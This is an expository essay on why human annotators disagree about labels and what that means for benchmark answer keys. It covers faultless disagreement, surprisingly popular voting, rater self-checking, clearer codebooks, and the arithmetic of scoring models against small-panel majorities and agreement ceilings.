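Both sides of a dispute may also be right. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines the term as a disagreement in which one person believes a statement, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both women know both painters' work well and have thought about it carefully. There may be nothing either could learn that ought to change her mind.

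A short proof seems to show that when two people disagree, one of them must be mistaken. Suppose that A believes a statement and B believes its negation. If the statement is true, B believes something untrue, and if its negation is true, A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The proof applies to any statement, including statements about painters.

One could accept the proof and conclude that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, though not to blame. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because someone who overlooked no evidence and reasoned flawlessly would still have a false belief. One could also read the two judgements as reports of preference ("I prefer Matisse"), which do not conflict. But the judgement and the report cannot be the same, because if Olivia changes her mind after seeing more paintings, she will think that her old judgement was false, while it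 will still be true that she preferred Matisse at the time.

Kölbel instead changes the rule about mistakes. On his account, it is a mistake to believe what is untrue *from one's own perspective*. People can have different perspectives on taste but not on whether there are 25 chairs in a room, so one side in a dispute about the chairs must be wrong. The drawback is that all truth becomes relative to a perspective, even on subjects where everyone's perspective gives the same result.

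If Kölbel is right, two raters can give opposite labels to "Nice one, genius" and both be correct. But he does not claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. In his example, a man is at fault because he thinks one film star prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the other looked like. Similarly, a rater who has overlooked the sarcasm has made an ordinary mistake.

Since careless and considered votes look alike, votes alone cannot show that a disagreement is faultless. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn of circular reasoning, in which researchers take differing labels as a sign that a task is subjective and then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how many of the differences are legitimate. To avoid this, they need other evidence, such as raters' reasons or their answers to a reworded question.

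### When the majority is wrong

Agreement is not proof of truth either. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people in one study said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer from the same crowd, without knowing who the experts are. It has four steps:

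1. Ask everyone whether the statement is true, and what percentage of the others will say that it is.
2. Count the votes for each answer.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that got more votes than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this can work, imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes even though it is not, because they know it as a large, historic city. In a simplified version by Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, the people who vote yes expect 90% to vote yes, and those who vote no expect 60%. The average prediction is

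0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

"No" receives 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 22%, so the method selects "no" even though 60% voted "yes". The method works because people who know about Harrisburg expect most others to get the question wrong, while people who get it wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

The predictions add information that votes and confidence lack. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions for idealised respondents who reason perfectly from their evidence. The votes and the confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers are opposite:

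| | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Is it the capital? | No | Yes |

No formula that uses only votes and confidence can give the right answer to both questions. Neither can an answer key that researchers build from a soft label, however many raters they recruit.

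Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art questions show how a majority vote can do worse than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most works are cheap, and a vote counts this shared assumption once for each person who holds it.

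The method can still fail if the respondents know too little or their evidence is misleading. The researchers also tested it only on questions whose answers they could check. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for matters such as artistic merit too, where Kölbel would say that opposite answers can both be correct. The method would also produce a label for the parachute item, since it needs only votes and predictions. That label would be evidence of the truth only if exactly one of the two answers were correct.

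### Two reliable panels that disagree

In the Philadelphia example, we can check an atlas to see who is right. Deciding between two panels is much harder when there is nothing comparable to look up. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines such a case in SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge, a version of the language model Qwen2.5, score the same summaries.

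The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The same judge therefore appears either fairly good or useless, depending on which panel it is compared with.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which they would not have done if they had been careless. One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Narayanan also estimated each panel's reliability, which is roughly the expected correlation between its average scores and those of another panel of the same kind and size. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers.

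Weakness alone does not explain why the judge predicted the crowdworkers' scores poorly. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, the largest 64 times as big as the smallest. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' averages no better than the judge did.

If the two panels had measured the same quality with these reliabilities, standard test theory predicts that their average coherence scores would have a correlation of about

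√(0.79 × 0.83) ≈ 0.81

The actual figure was 0.04. Both panels were reliable, so at least one must have lacked *validity*, meaning that it measured something other than coherence as the researchers intended it. Correcting for noise among the raters cannot reveal this problem, because neither panel's average is especially noisy.

The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, as one would expect by chance. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, perhaps its topic.

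This makes the crowdworkers' scores a poor basis for ranking the systems, but it does not prove that the experts ranked them correctly, because scores can separate systems consistently and still reflect the wrong quality. The crowdworkers also rated once and anonymously, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. In the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap between the two groups and warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work.

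Which panel to trust depends partly on the question. If researchers want to know how ordinary readers rate a summary, three experts are the wrong people to ask, though five crowdworkers are a very small sample. But whether a summary contradicts its article is a matter of fact, so a careful comparison of the two texts could show that either panel was wrong.

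## How to find out why people disagree about an item

Narayanan could not explain why experts and crowdworkers scored the same summaries so differently, because it is seldom possible to tell from scores alone why people gave them. People could disagree about whether "Nice one, genius" is an insult for at least five reasons, and each requires a different test.

| Cause | How it could split a panel on "Nice one, genius" | Test |
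|---|---|---|
| Slips | Some raters skim the reply and miss the word "genius" | Ask the same raters again, or ask new ones |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | Some raters do not recognise English sarcasm | Ask experts, or give raters more time or training |
| Ambiguous text | The words fit both a friendly joke and a sneer | Add context, or ask raters how they read the text |
| Underspecified instructions | No rule covers friendly mockery | Clarify the rule and leave the text unchanged |
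| Differing values or tastes | Raters agree that it is mockery but differ on how much mockery is acceptable | Settle the text and the rule, then see whether the same people still take the same side |

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper on language inference, argues that researchers should identify the kinds of ambiguity behind a disagreement instead of only modelling how the votes are distributed. Several causes can affect the same item, so one test usually rules out some causes but leaves more than one possible.

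### Repeating the question

Slips happen largely by chance, so a split caused by slips should fade or shift when new people label the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements about language inference very often persist as more ratings come in.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed each pair to 50 online workers. The workers moved a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first, from definitely not true to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

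If all the raters had the same answer in mind and differed only through error, their ratings would form a single hump, narrow for an easy pair and wide for a hard one. Two competing interpretations would produce two humps. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several, then checked which curve better predicted the ten ratings.

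One hump was enough for most pairs. For about 20% of pairs, the flexible curve had a second hump with more than a fifth of the total weight, and where the two curves differed, the extra humps usually improved the prediction. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether what a person confesses must be true.

The slider also separates two causes of a split vote. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) point out in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* that the split can come from one uncertain inference or from several definite ones. If everyone thinks a statement is fairly likely, some will choose "entailment" and others "neutral", but their slider ratings will cluster around one value.

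Even when a split recurs, one side may be wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case, in which raters disagreed about inferences from sentences like "She began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading. Typically only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario.

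Agreement does not prove that a text is clear, either. Jiang and de Marneffe examined items in which the second sentence adds something that the first does not mention. Of 100 raters, 97 accepted the added words "said the report", 32 accepted "American" and 7 accepted "all year round". Raters can therefore split over this kind of addition, or nearly all agree, whether for or against accepting it.

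### Asking raters to check their own labels

The person who gave a label can often show whether it was a slip, but new raters cannot. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labeled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. The raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

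At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and reasons given for each item, including their own, with no names shown. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label on an item counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

Raters upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. The 500 items started with 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per item, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. Raters withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones. This left an average of 1.50 labels per item, so errors accounted for only about a third of the labels beyond the first on each item. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

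The paper also gives a much higher figure, with raters identifying errors in 37.6% of the items (188). This is more than the 129 erroneous labels, so it presumably counts every rejected reason, even when the label itself was not counted as an error.

A label's rarity is weak evidence that it is an error. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 raters had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least-chosen labels were errors. Researchers who delete rare labels as noise would therefore delete many that the annotators who gave them still defend.

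Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who checks it. In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that they "can cost as much as $5". One rater labelled the pair a contradiction because the first sentence mentions cents, not dollars. This rater later rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum, but two of the other three raters accepted it. The label is therefore an error by the rater's own check but valid by the judgement of most peers.

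Self-checking has other limits. Raters saw everyone's reasons, so some may have changed their minds because an argument persuaded them rather than because they had made a slip. People can also stand by a mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to ask whether the disagreement came from the items or from the people. They modelled the chance that one rater, acting as judge, accepts another rater's label:

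log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair

Each term after the constant is an adjustment that the model estimates. If some items are confusing, acceptance should vary mostly between items. If raters have their own standards, it should vary between judges and between pairs, because some people will consistently accept each other's reasoning. The adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.97 for items, 1.08 for judges, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for labellers. Judges differed in strictness at least as much as items differed in how hard they were to judge.

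Chew and colleagues concluded that individual interpretation describes the data better than a single shared truth. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from four people. The 16 pairs also include each rater judging their own labels, so part of the pair effect may be people favouring their own reasons. Chew and colleagues warn that two raters can agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, and that experts and novices can form separate groups. The study's statistics would look similar in all these cases.

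### Adding information

If raters disagree because a text leaves out a fact, they should agree more once they have that fact. SNLI is well suited to this test because researchers can replace each photo caption with the photo itself. *In the Eye of the Beholder* makes this swap for 225 items whose original label was neutral. The same five raters judged each item first with the caption and later with the photo. Each time, they gave a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

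| Change from caption to photo | Items |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount of disagreement, different mix of labels | 22 |
| Unanimous both times, but for a different label | 27 |
| No change in the votes | 28 |

The average entropy of the votes was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 bits with photos, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missing facts can explain the 63 items on which raters disagreed less with photos, but on a larger number of items the photo gave them something new to disagree about.

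The raters' reasons help explain the different outcomes. One statement, about a picture of a dog playing with a football, was "The dog is happy." Three raters chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each gave the same answer with the caption as with the photo. The photo could not settle the disagreement because it was about whether play is enough to show that a dog is happy.

With the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five raters chose neutral for the statement that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photo, two chose neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. Those who chose contradiction focused on the man shooting instead of posing, while the rater who chose entailment focused on the hunting. For a third item, about two snarling pit bulls, the answer depended on whether raters could recognise the breed. That is a matter of knowledge, so a dog expert could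 probably settle it.

Confidence scores show whether the people on each side would rather have abstained. For captions, average confidence was 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items with a three-to-two split, so raters were a little less sure when they disagreed, but still fairly confident.

The design also reveals a lack of skill in models. Thirteen models that can process images matched the majority label on 70% to 91% of the items with captions, but on only 45% to 62% with photos. They did worse with photos even on items where the raters were unanimous, so human disagreement cannot explain the whole gap.

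Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had earlier varied how much text raters saw. They showed raters two related words, sentences containing those words, or the same sentences with a whole paragraph before the second one. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group judged the statement about picnicking false and a smaller group stayed neutral. The evidence that ratings formed separate humps was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with words alone. Longer texts take more effort, which could make ratings noisier, but random noise should widen a single hump rather than produce separate ones.

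### Clarifying the instructions

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the rule, as Röttger and colleagues did when they gave some of their hate-speech raters detailed guidelines. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) combined this test with a broad comparison of people and language models.

The three authors, all PhD students, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study at random. For each question, they wrote a codebook (written labelling instructions) based on the description in the published article. They then labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude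 Opus 4.6.

The students' alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven with a lower one. They set one student's labels aside and called a text clear if the other two students agreed on it and ambiguous if they disagreed. They measured how often each model matched the labels they had set aside, and repeated this for all three students.

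| | Higher-reliability studies | Lower-reliability studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model–student alpha, without Mistral-7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' match with the third student, other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' match with the third student, other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models, students unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
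| Disagreement among models, students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This measure is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. An 11-to-2 split gives 0.26. The models therefore agreed almost completely on texts that the students agreed on, and noticeably less on texts that divided the students.

To test the instructions directly, the team revised one codebook for deciding whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. When the students relabelled the same texts with the revised codebook, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

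The paper describes the revised codebook as having clearer definitions and more explicit rules. But the two versions printed in its appendix have the same definition and rules, and the main addition is four worked examples, two for each answer.

The students had also seen the texts before, and one of the authors had written the new codebook, so practice, memory and inside knowledge may explain some of the improvement. Nakamura and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly assigning 165 crowdworkers to one of the original tasks or to the revised one. They report that the clearer codebook improved the crowdworkers' labels too, but there were 15 versions, and each had only about 11 workers.

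Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, describes a test that memory could not affect. A model judge checked other models' wrong solutions to maths problems for a particular fault, in which the model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of eleven languages judged the same solutions. Two rounds of human raters agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.659), but the judge agreed much less with the second round (kappa 0.147). Beesetty then gave the same judge the humans' instructions word for word, including a narrower definition and an example. Its kappa rose to 0.636, almost the human level, which shows that it could already do the task but had been following a different rule.

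Reading the disputed items showed that translation errors also caused disagreement. The judge had reported the fault 1.81 times as often as the first round of native speakers. Much of the excess came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations omitted a necessary clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. Excluding the round of testing that contained these problems, the ratio was 1.17. New instructions cannot fix such an item, and any model that answers the question as written loses credit.

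### Ambiguity, difficulty or stipulation

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in texts and coding rules is a common source of disagreement among people and models. But they call a text ambiguous whenever two students disagree about it, so comparing "clear" and "ambiguous" texts shows only that the texts that divide people also divide models. Texts that are hard but have a correct answer could produce the same pattern.

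If the texts were merely hard, specialists should agree on them more often than students. Nakamura and colleagues recruited two experts on climate security and three on fiscal policy, who each labelled 20 of the study's texts in their field. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and half were those they agreed on least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, the same rates as the students.

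Expertise made no visible difference, which is evidence against the idea that the students disagreed because they lacked knowledge. But the sample is small, and some texts may be hard even for experts. The experts also used the same codebooks as everyone else, so they could not make up for a missing rule.

Repeated answers from one model are less informative. Seven models each labelled every text ten times. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and on 11% of the other texts. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while four showed no clear difference. A model's answers might vary because a text allows two answers or because the model cannot reliably produce the right one.

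The revised codebook is better evidence of a gap in the instructions, because agreement more than doubled on the same texts. But worked examples can teach people a skill as well as a rule. To separate these effects, researchers could give one group practice on similar texts without the rule, and another group the rule without practice.

A more serious objection is that a codebook can produce agreement simply by dictating the answer. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by labelling them all "no", can increase agreement while reducing validity.

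In the Cold War task, the original study's labels offer a partial check on whether the new codebook imposed an arbitrary rule. If it had, the students should have agreed with one another but not with the original annotators. They disagreed with the original labels about as often as they disagreed among themselves, so the revision seems to have brought them closer to the rule that the original study used. This check doesn't show whether that rule draws the line between politics and military matters in the right place.

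Unclear instructions probably caused much of the disagreement in this one task. Ambiguity is also a plausible explanation for the other 13, but the students' labels are not enough to confirm it. Even with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written for two further studies, the students' alpha was only 0.51 and 0.55, close to the original annotators' 0.45 and 0.56. Nakamura and colleagues accept that some texts will stay ambiguous under any codebook, and they propose reporting a range of possible results for these texts.

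### Looking for opposing camps

People who understand both the text and the rule may still differ about what matters. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an index that picks out items with opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the low, middle and high parts of a scale. The index is 1 if half the raters choose each extreme, and 0 if nobody chooses one of the extremes. In a dataset on offensive language, six raters judged a joke that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three of them called it offensive, so its index is 1. Another post told men not to use degrading words for their girlfriends. Two of its five raters called it offensive, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

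The two posts have similar scores on the index, but raters probably disagreed about them for different reasons. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some raters saw contempt in the Trump joke while others saw legitimate political humour, which could be a difference in values. In the other post, some raters seem to have reacted to the degrading words and others to the writer's intention. A guideline stating whether quoted insults count might settle that disagreement without changing anyone's values. With only five or six raters, one or two mistaken ratings can also look like a group with a different view.

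To show that values cause a disagreement, researchers would first have to clarify the rule and then check whether the same people take the same side on related items. The evidence would be even stronger if the sides matched beliefs that the researchers had measured separately. Researchers need to make the same checks when people disagree about which chatbot reply they prefer, because a difference in taste and an unstated standard can produce the same votes.

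### Matching test results to a low score

The table shows whether each test result suggests that a low score comes from weak skill, an unreliable answer key or the lack of a single correct answer. It also lists other causes that could have produced the same result.

| Test result | Reading of a low score that it supports | Causes that remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| A large new panel agrees on a label that differs from the key | Unreliable key | The new majority may share a mistake |
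| A new panel splits in the same way | Weak skill or no single correct answer; random slips become unlikely | Shared difficulty, ambiguity, unclear rules and differing values can all recur |
| Raters withdraw the label that the key contains | Unreliable key | Other people's arguments may have persuaded them |
| Raters stand by different labels and give relevant reasons | No single correct answer | People also defend mistakes, and they may be following different rules |
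| Added facts bring raters together | No single correct answer to the original item | The facts may have made a hard but answerable item easier |
| Experts agree where other raters split | Weak skill if the key has the experts' answer, unreliable key if it does not | Experts may share a convention instead of knowledge |
| Clearer instructions bring raters together | No single correct answer under the old instructions | The new rule may have taught a skill or settled cases by stipulation |
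| The same people stay on opposite sides after the text and rule are clear | No single correct answer, because values or tastes differ | Shared shortcuts and unequal expertise can also create stable camps |
| The item turns out to be defective | Unreliable key | The model may lack the skill to answer a repaired version |

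## Scoring against the majority answer and comparing with people

Few benchmarks come with tests of why their raters disagreed. Researchers usually score a model against the majority labels, and many then compare this score with how well people agree, to see whether the model matches human performance. Both the score and the comparison can mislead on contested items, even when every rater is careful.

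### The arithmetic of a split population

Suppose that 60% of a large population would answer "yes" to an item and 40% would answer "no", which makes "yes" the population's preferred answer. Researchers draw an odd number of raters, n, at random and put the majority label in the key. The chance that this label is "yes" is

M(n) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of "yes" votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. For three raters, M is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For five it is 0.683, and for 101 it is about 0.98.

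A model that always answers "yes" scores M. A new person from the same population answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, so this person's expected score is

0.6 × M + 0.4 × (1 − M)

which is about 0.54 for a five-rater key.

| Raters behind the key | Model that always gives the preferred answer | New person | Rater whose own vote is in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 100% |
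| 3 | 65% | 53% | 76% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 60% |

Against the five-rater key, the model scores almost 15 points higher than the new person. It looks superhuman only because it never gives the less popular answer. A model that imitated the population perfectly, answering "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, would score 54%, the same as a person.

The last column shows how much the result depends on which person the model is compared with. A rater whose vote counts in the five-rater key scores 70%, slightly more than the model, because that vote pulls the majority towards the rater's own answer. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (2008), on software that assigns diagnosis codes to medical records, reports this effect in real data. One of its three raters had F1 scores of about 74 and 66 against the other two, but 84 against the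 majority label. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed codes against wrongly added ones. The paper suggests testing a fourth rater who has no vote in the key.

A small panel also makes models look more alike than they are. If a model gives the preferred answer on a share s of such items, its expected score against five-rater labels is 0.317 + 0.365s. Two models that give the preferred answer on 90% and 80% of the items would score about 65% and 61%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to less than four points.

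The key is worse still for items that researchers select because five raters split three to two. The chance that the three have the preferred answer is then

(0.6³ × 0.4²) / (0.6³ × 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.4³) = 0.6

On these items, the majority label from five raters is therefore no better a guide than the label from one rater picked at random. This helps explain why larger panels overturned so many labels in ChaosNLI.

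All these figures stay the same if "yes" is the correct answer and each rater independently has a 60% chance of giving that answer. The model that always says "yes" would then be right every time and still score 68% against the majority answer of five raters. If both answers are defensible, its score measures only how well it predicts the more popular one.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen true label. This bound depends on ruling out mistakes that the model shares with most raters, such as the one in the Philadelphia example.

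### Weighting the raters

A plain majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the answers and each rater's reliability together. It first uses the majority labels to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a particular answer is correct. It then recalculates the most probable answer to every item, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If there are two equally common answers and a rater is right with probability a on both, that rater's vote has weight log(a / (1 − a)). With natural logarithms, this is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the first can outvote five of the second. This weighting improves the answer key when raters differ in skill, but the method assumes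 that each item has exactly one true label and that raters err independently. Someone who consistently holds a minority view therefore looks like a bad rater and loses weight on every item.

Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, used a simplified version that treats all raters as equally accurate and all items as equally hard. Raters read three story summaries and decided which of two stories was more similar to the third. The first two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. If each picks the true answer with probability a, they agree with probability

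a² + (1 − a)² = 0.67

which gives a ≈ 0.79. Hatzel and colleagues also allowed for the raters' tendency to choose the first story, and arrived at 78%. They estimated that a label is right about 92% of the time if the first two raters agreed on it. If a third rater had to break a tie, it is right only 78% of the time, because the first two votes cancel out. The average for the whole key is 89%.

This calculation uses only the rate at which raters agreed and no evidence about the stories. If every item divided readers 79 to 21 as a matter of taste, the raters would agree just as often, and the "accuracy" of 78% would only reflect the size of the majority. Hatzel and colleagues call 89% an upper limit because their assumptions do not fully hold, and they accept that the idea of a true label does not capture the ambiguity of the task. When they reread items that most systems had missed, they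 found very ambiguous items but no clear errors in the answer key.

Their estimates can still help explain a low score. The competing systems averaged 68% on items where the first two raters had agreed and 60% on the 74 test items that needed a third. A system that is right on 71% of the items in each group, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, would score 68% against labels that are 92% right and 62% against labels that are 78% right. If the items have true answers, less reliable labels could therefore account for most of the eight-point drop, even if the second group is no harder.

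### Does human agreement limit a model's score?

Many researchers have assumed that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with one another. This was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016). They had 83 native speakers label more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained models on growing portions of the data. They measured the speakers' agreement and the models' performance with Krippendorff's alpha.

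| Language | Agreement between raters | Model's best result |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516, still rising |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

The Polish and Slovenian models stopped improving just below the raters' agreement, as the hypothesis predicts, but the Bulgarian model slightly exceeded it. Mozetič and colleagues thought an alpha below about 0.4 indicates a labelling problem, and advised against using agreement as a limit in such cases. But when they measured performance by F1, the Polish and Slovenian models also exceeded the raters, so this did not happen only with poor data.

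*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that the limit does not exist. In the simplest simulation, each item is a number x, and two simulated raters independently answer "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 0.4 that probability is about 60%, which matches the 60/40 item above. Each rater labelled a different half of a 1,000-item training set, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Both raters and the model then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the raters averaged 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the raters.

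The model scores higher than the raters because it learns which answer is more likely and always gives it. On the 60/40 item, it matches a rater 60% of the time, while two raters match each other only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

Real raters may be more consistent than this and may differ from one another in systematic ways, so Richie and colleagues varied the raters' consistency and how much their thresholds for "yes" differed. They also hid part of the relevant information from the model, and in half the settings made its answers as erratic as the raters'. On average, the model still scored higher than the raters in 46 of the 54 combinations. These included a setting the researchers considered realistic, in which the raters' thresholds differed slightly, the kappa between raters was 0.61, and the model lacked some information. When the raters' thresholds differed more, the model's lead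 grew, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

In most of the eight remaining combinations, the model lacked much information or answered erratically. The supposed limit may have seemed real for so long because older language models missed much of what people see in a text. Agreement also predicts performance to some extent. In the first simulation, the model tended to do better in runs where the raters agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48.

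Researchers can give up too early if they believe in a false ceiling on accuracy. For years, the best models were no more than about 90% accurate at telling normal from abnormal recordings of the brain's electrical activity on a standard dataset. Researchers conjectured that this was the limit because experts agree about as often. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues reached 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024). Earlier models had cut each recording into short pieces, learned from them as if every piece of an abnormal recording were abnormal, and averaged the results. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the results. Their score shows that the labels were far more predictable than experts' usual rate of agreement suggested, though it does not prove that the labels are medically correct.

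### Ceilings that do hold

The best possible expected score depends on what counts as the correct answer. On the 60/40 item, it is 60% against one random rater, 68% against the majority of five raters and 98% against the majority of 101. Researchers have worked out similar limits for rating scales, where the answer key is the panel's average rating and a model's score is its correlation with those averages.

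*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the highest correlation that a model can expect to reach with n raters per item:

ρ = √(V / (V + N/n))

V is the variance, across items, of the average score the whole population would give. N is the variance among raters on the same item, averaged over items. If V and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 with one rater per item, 0.91 with five and 0.98 with 20.

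*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this ceiling from a single set of ratings, even if some items have more raters or more disagreement than others. The method takes the variance of the panel averages and subtracts the part due to having few raters, which is each item's variance among raters divided by its number of raters, averaged over items. The ceiling is the square root of the share of variance that remains. Its square is the expected correlation between two similar panels, so Cumlin checked the method by splitting the ratings of four datasets on speech, films and music between two simulated panels. When the ratings were split by rater, the squared estimates were 0.80, 0.73, 0.26 and 0.50, and the actual correlations were 0.80, 0.73, 0.30 and 0.50.

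The ceiling is below 1, so it is higher than its square. A perfect predictor should therefore agree with a panel better than a second panel does, just as the simulated model agreed with each rater better than the raters agreed with each other.

Cumlin used the ceiling to examine a model that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech. On 2,500 clips with five raters each, its correlation with the average ratings was 0.87, and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with sudden bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39, but the ceiling fell only to 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the low correlation, and the model's prediction errors explain much of the rest.

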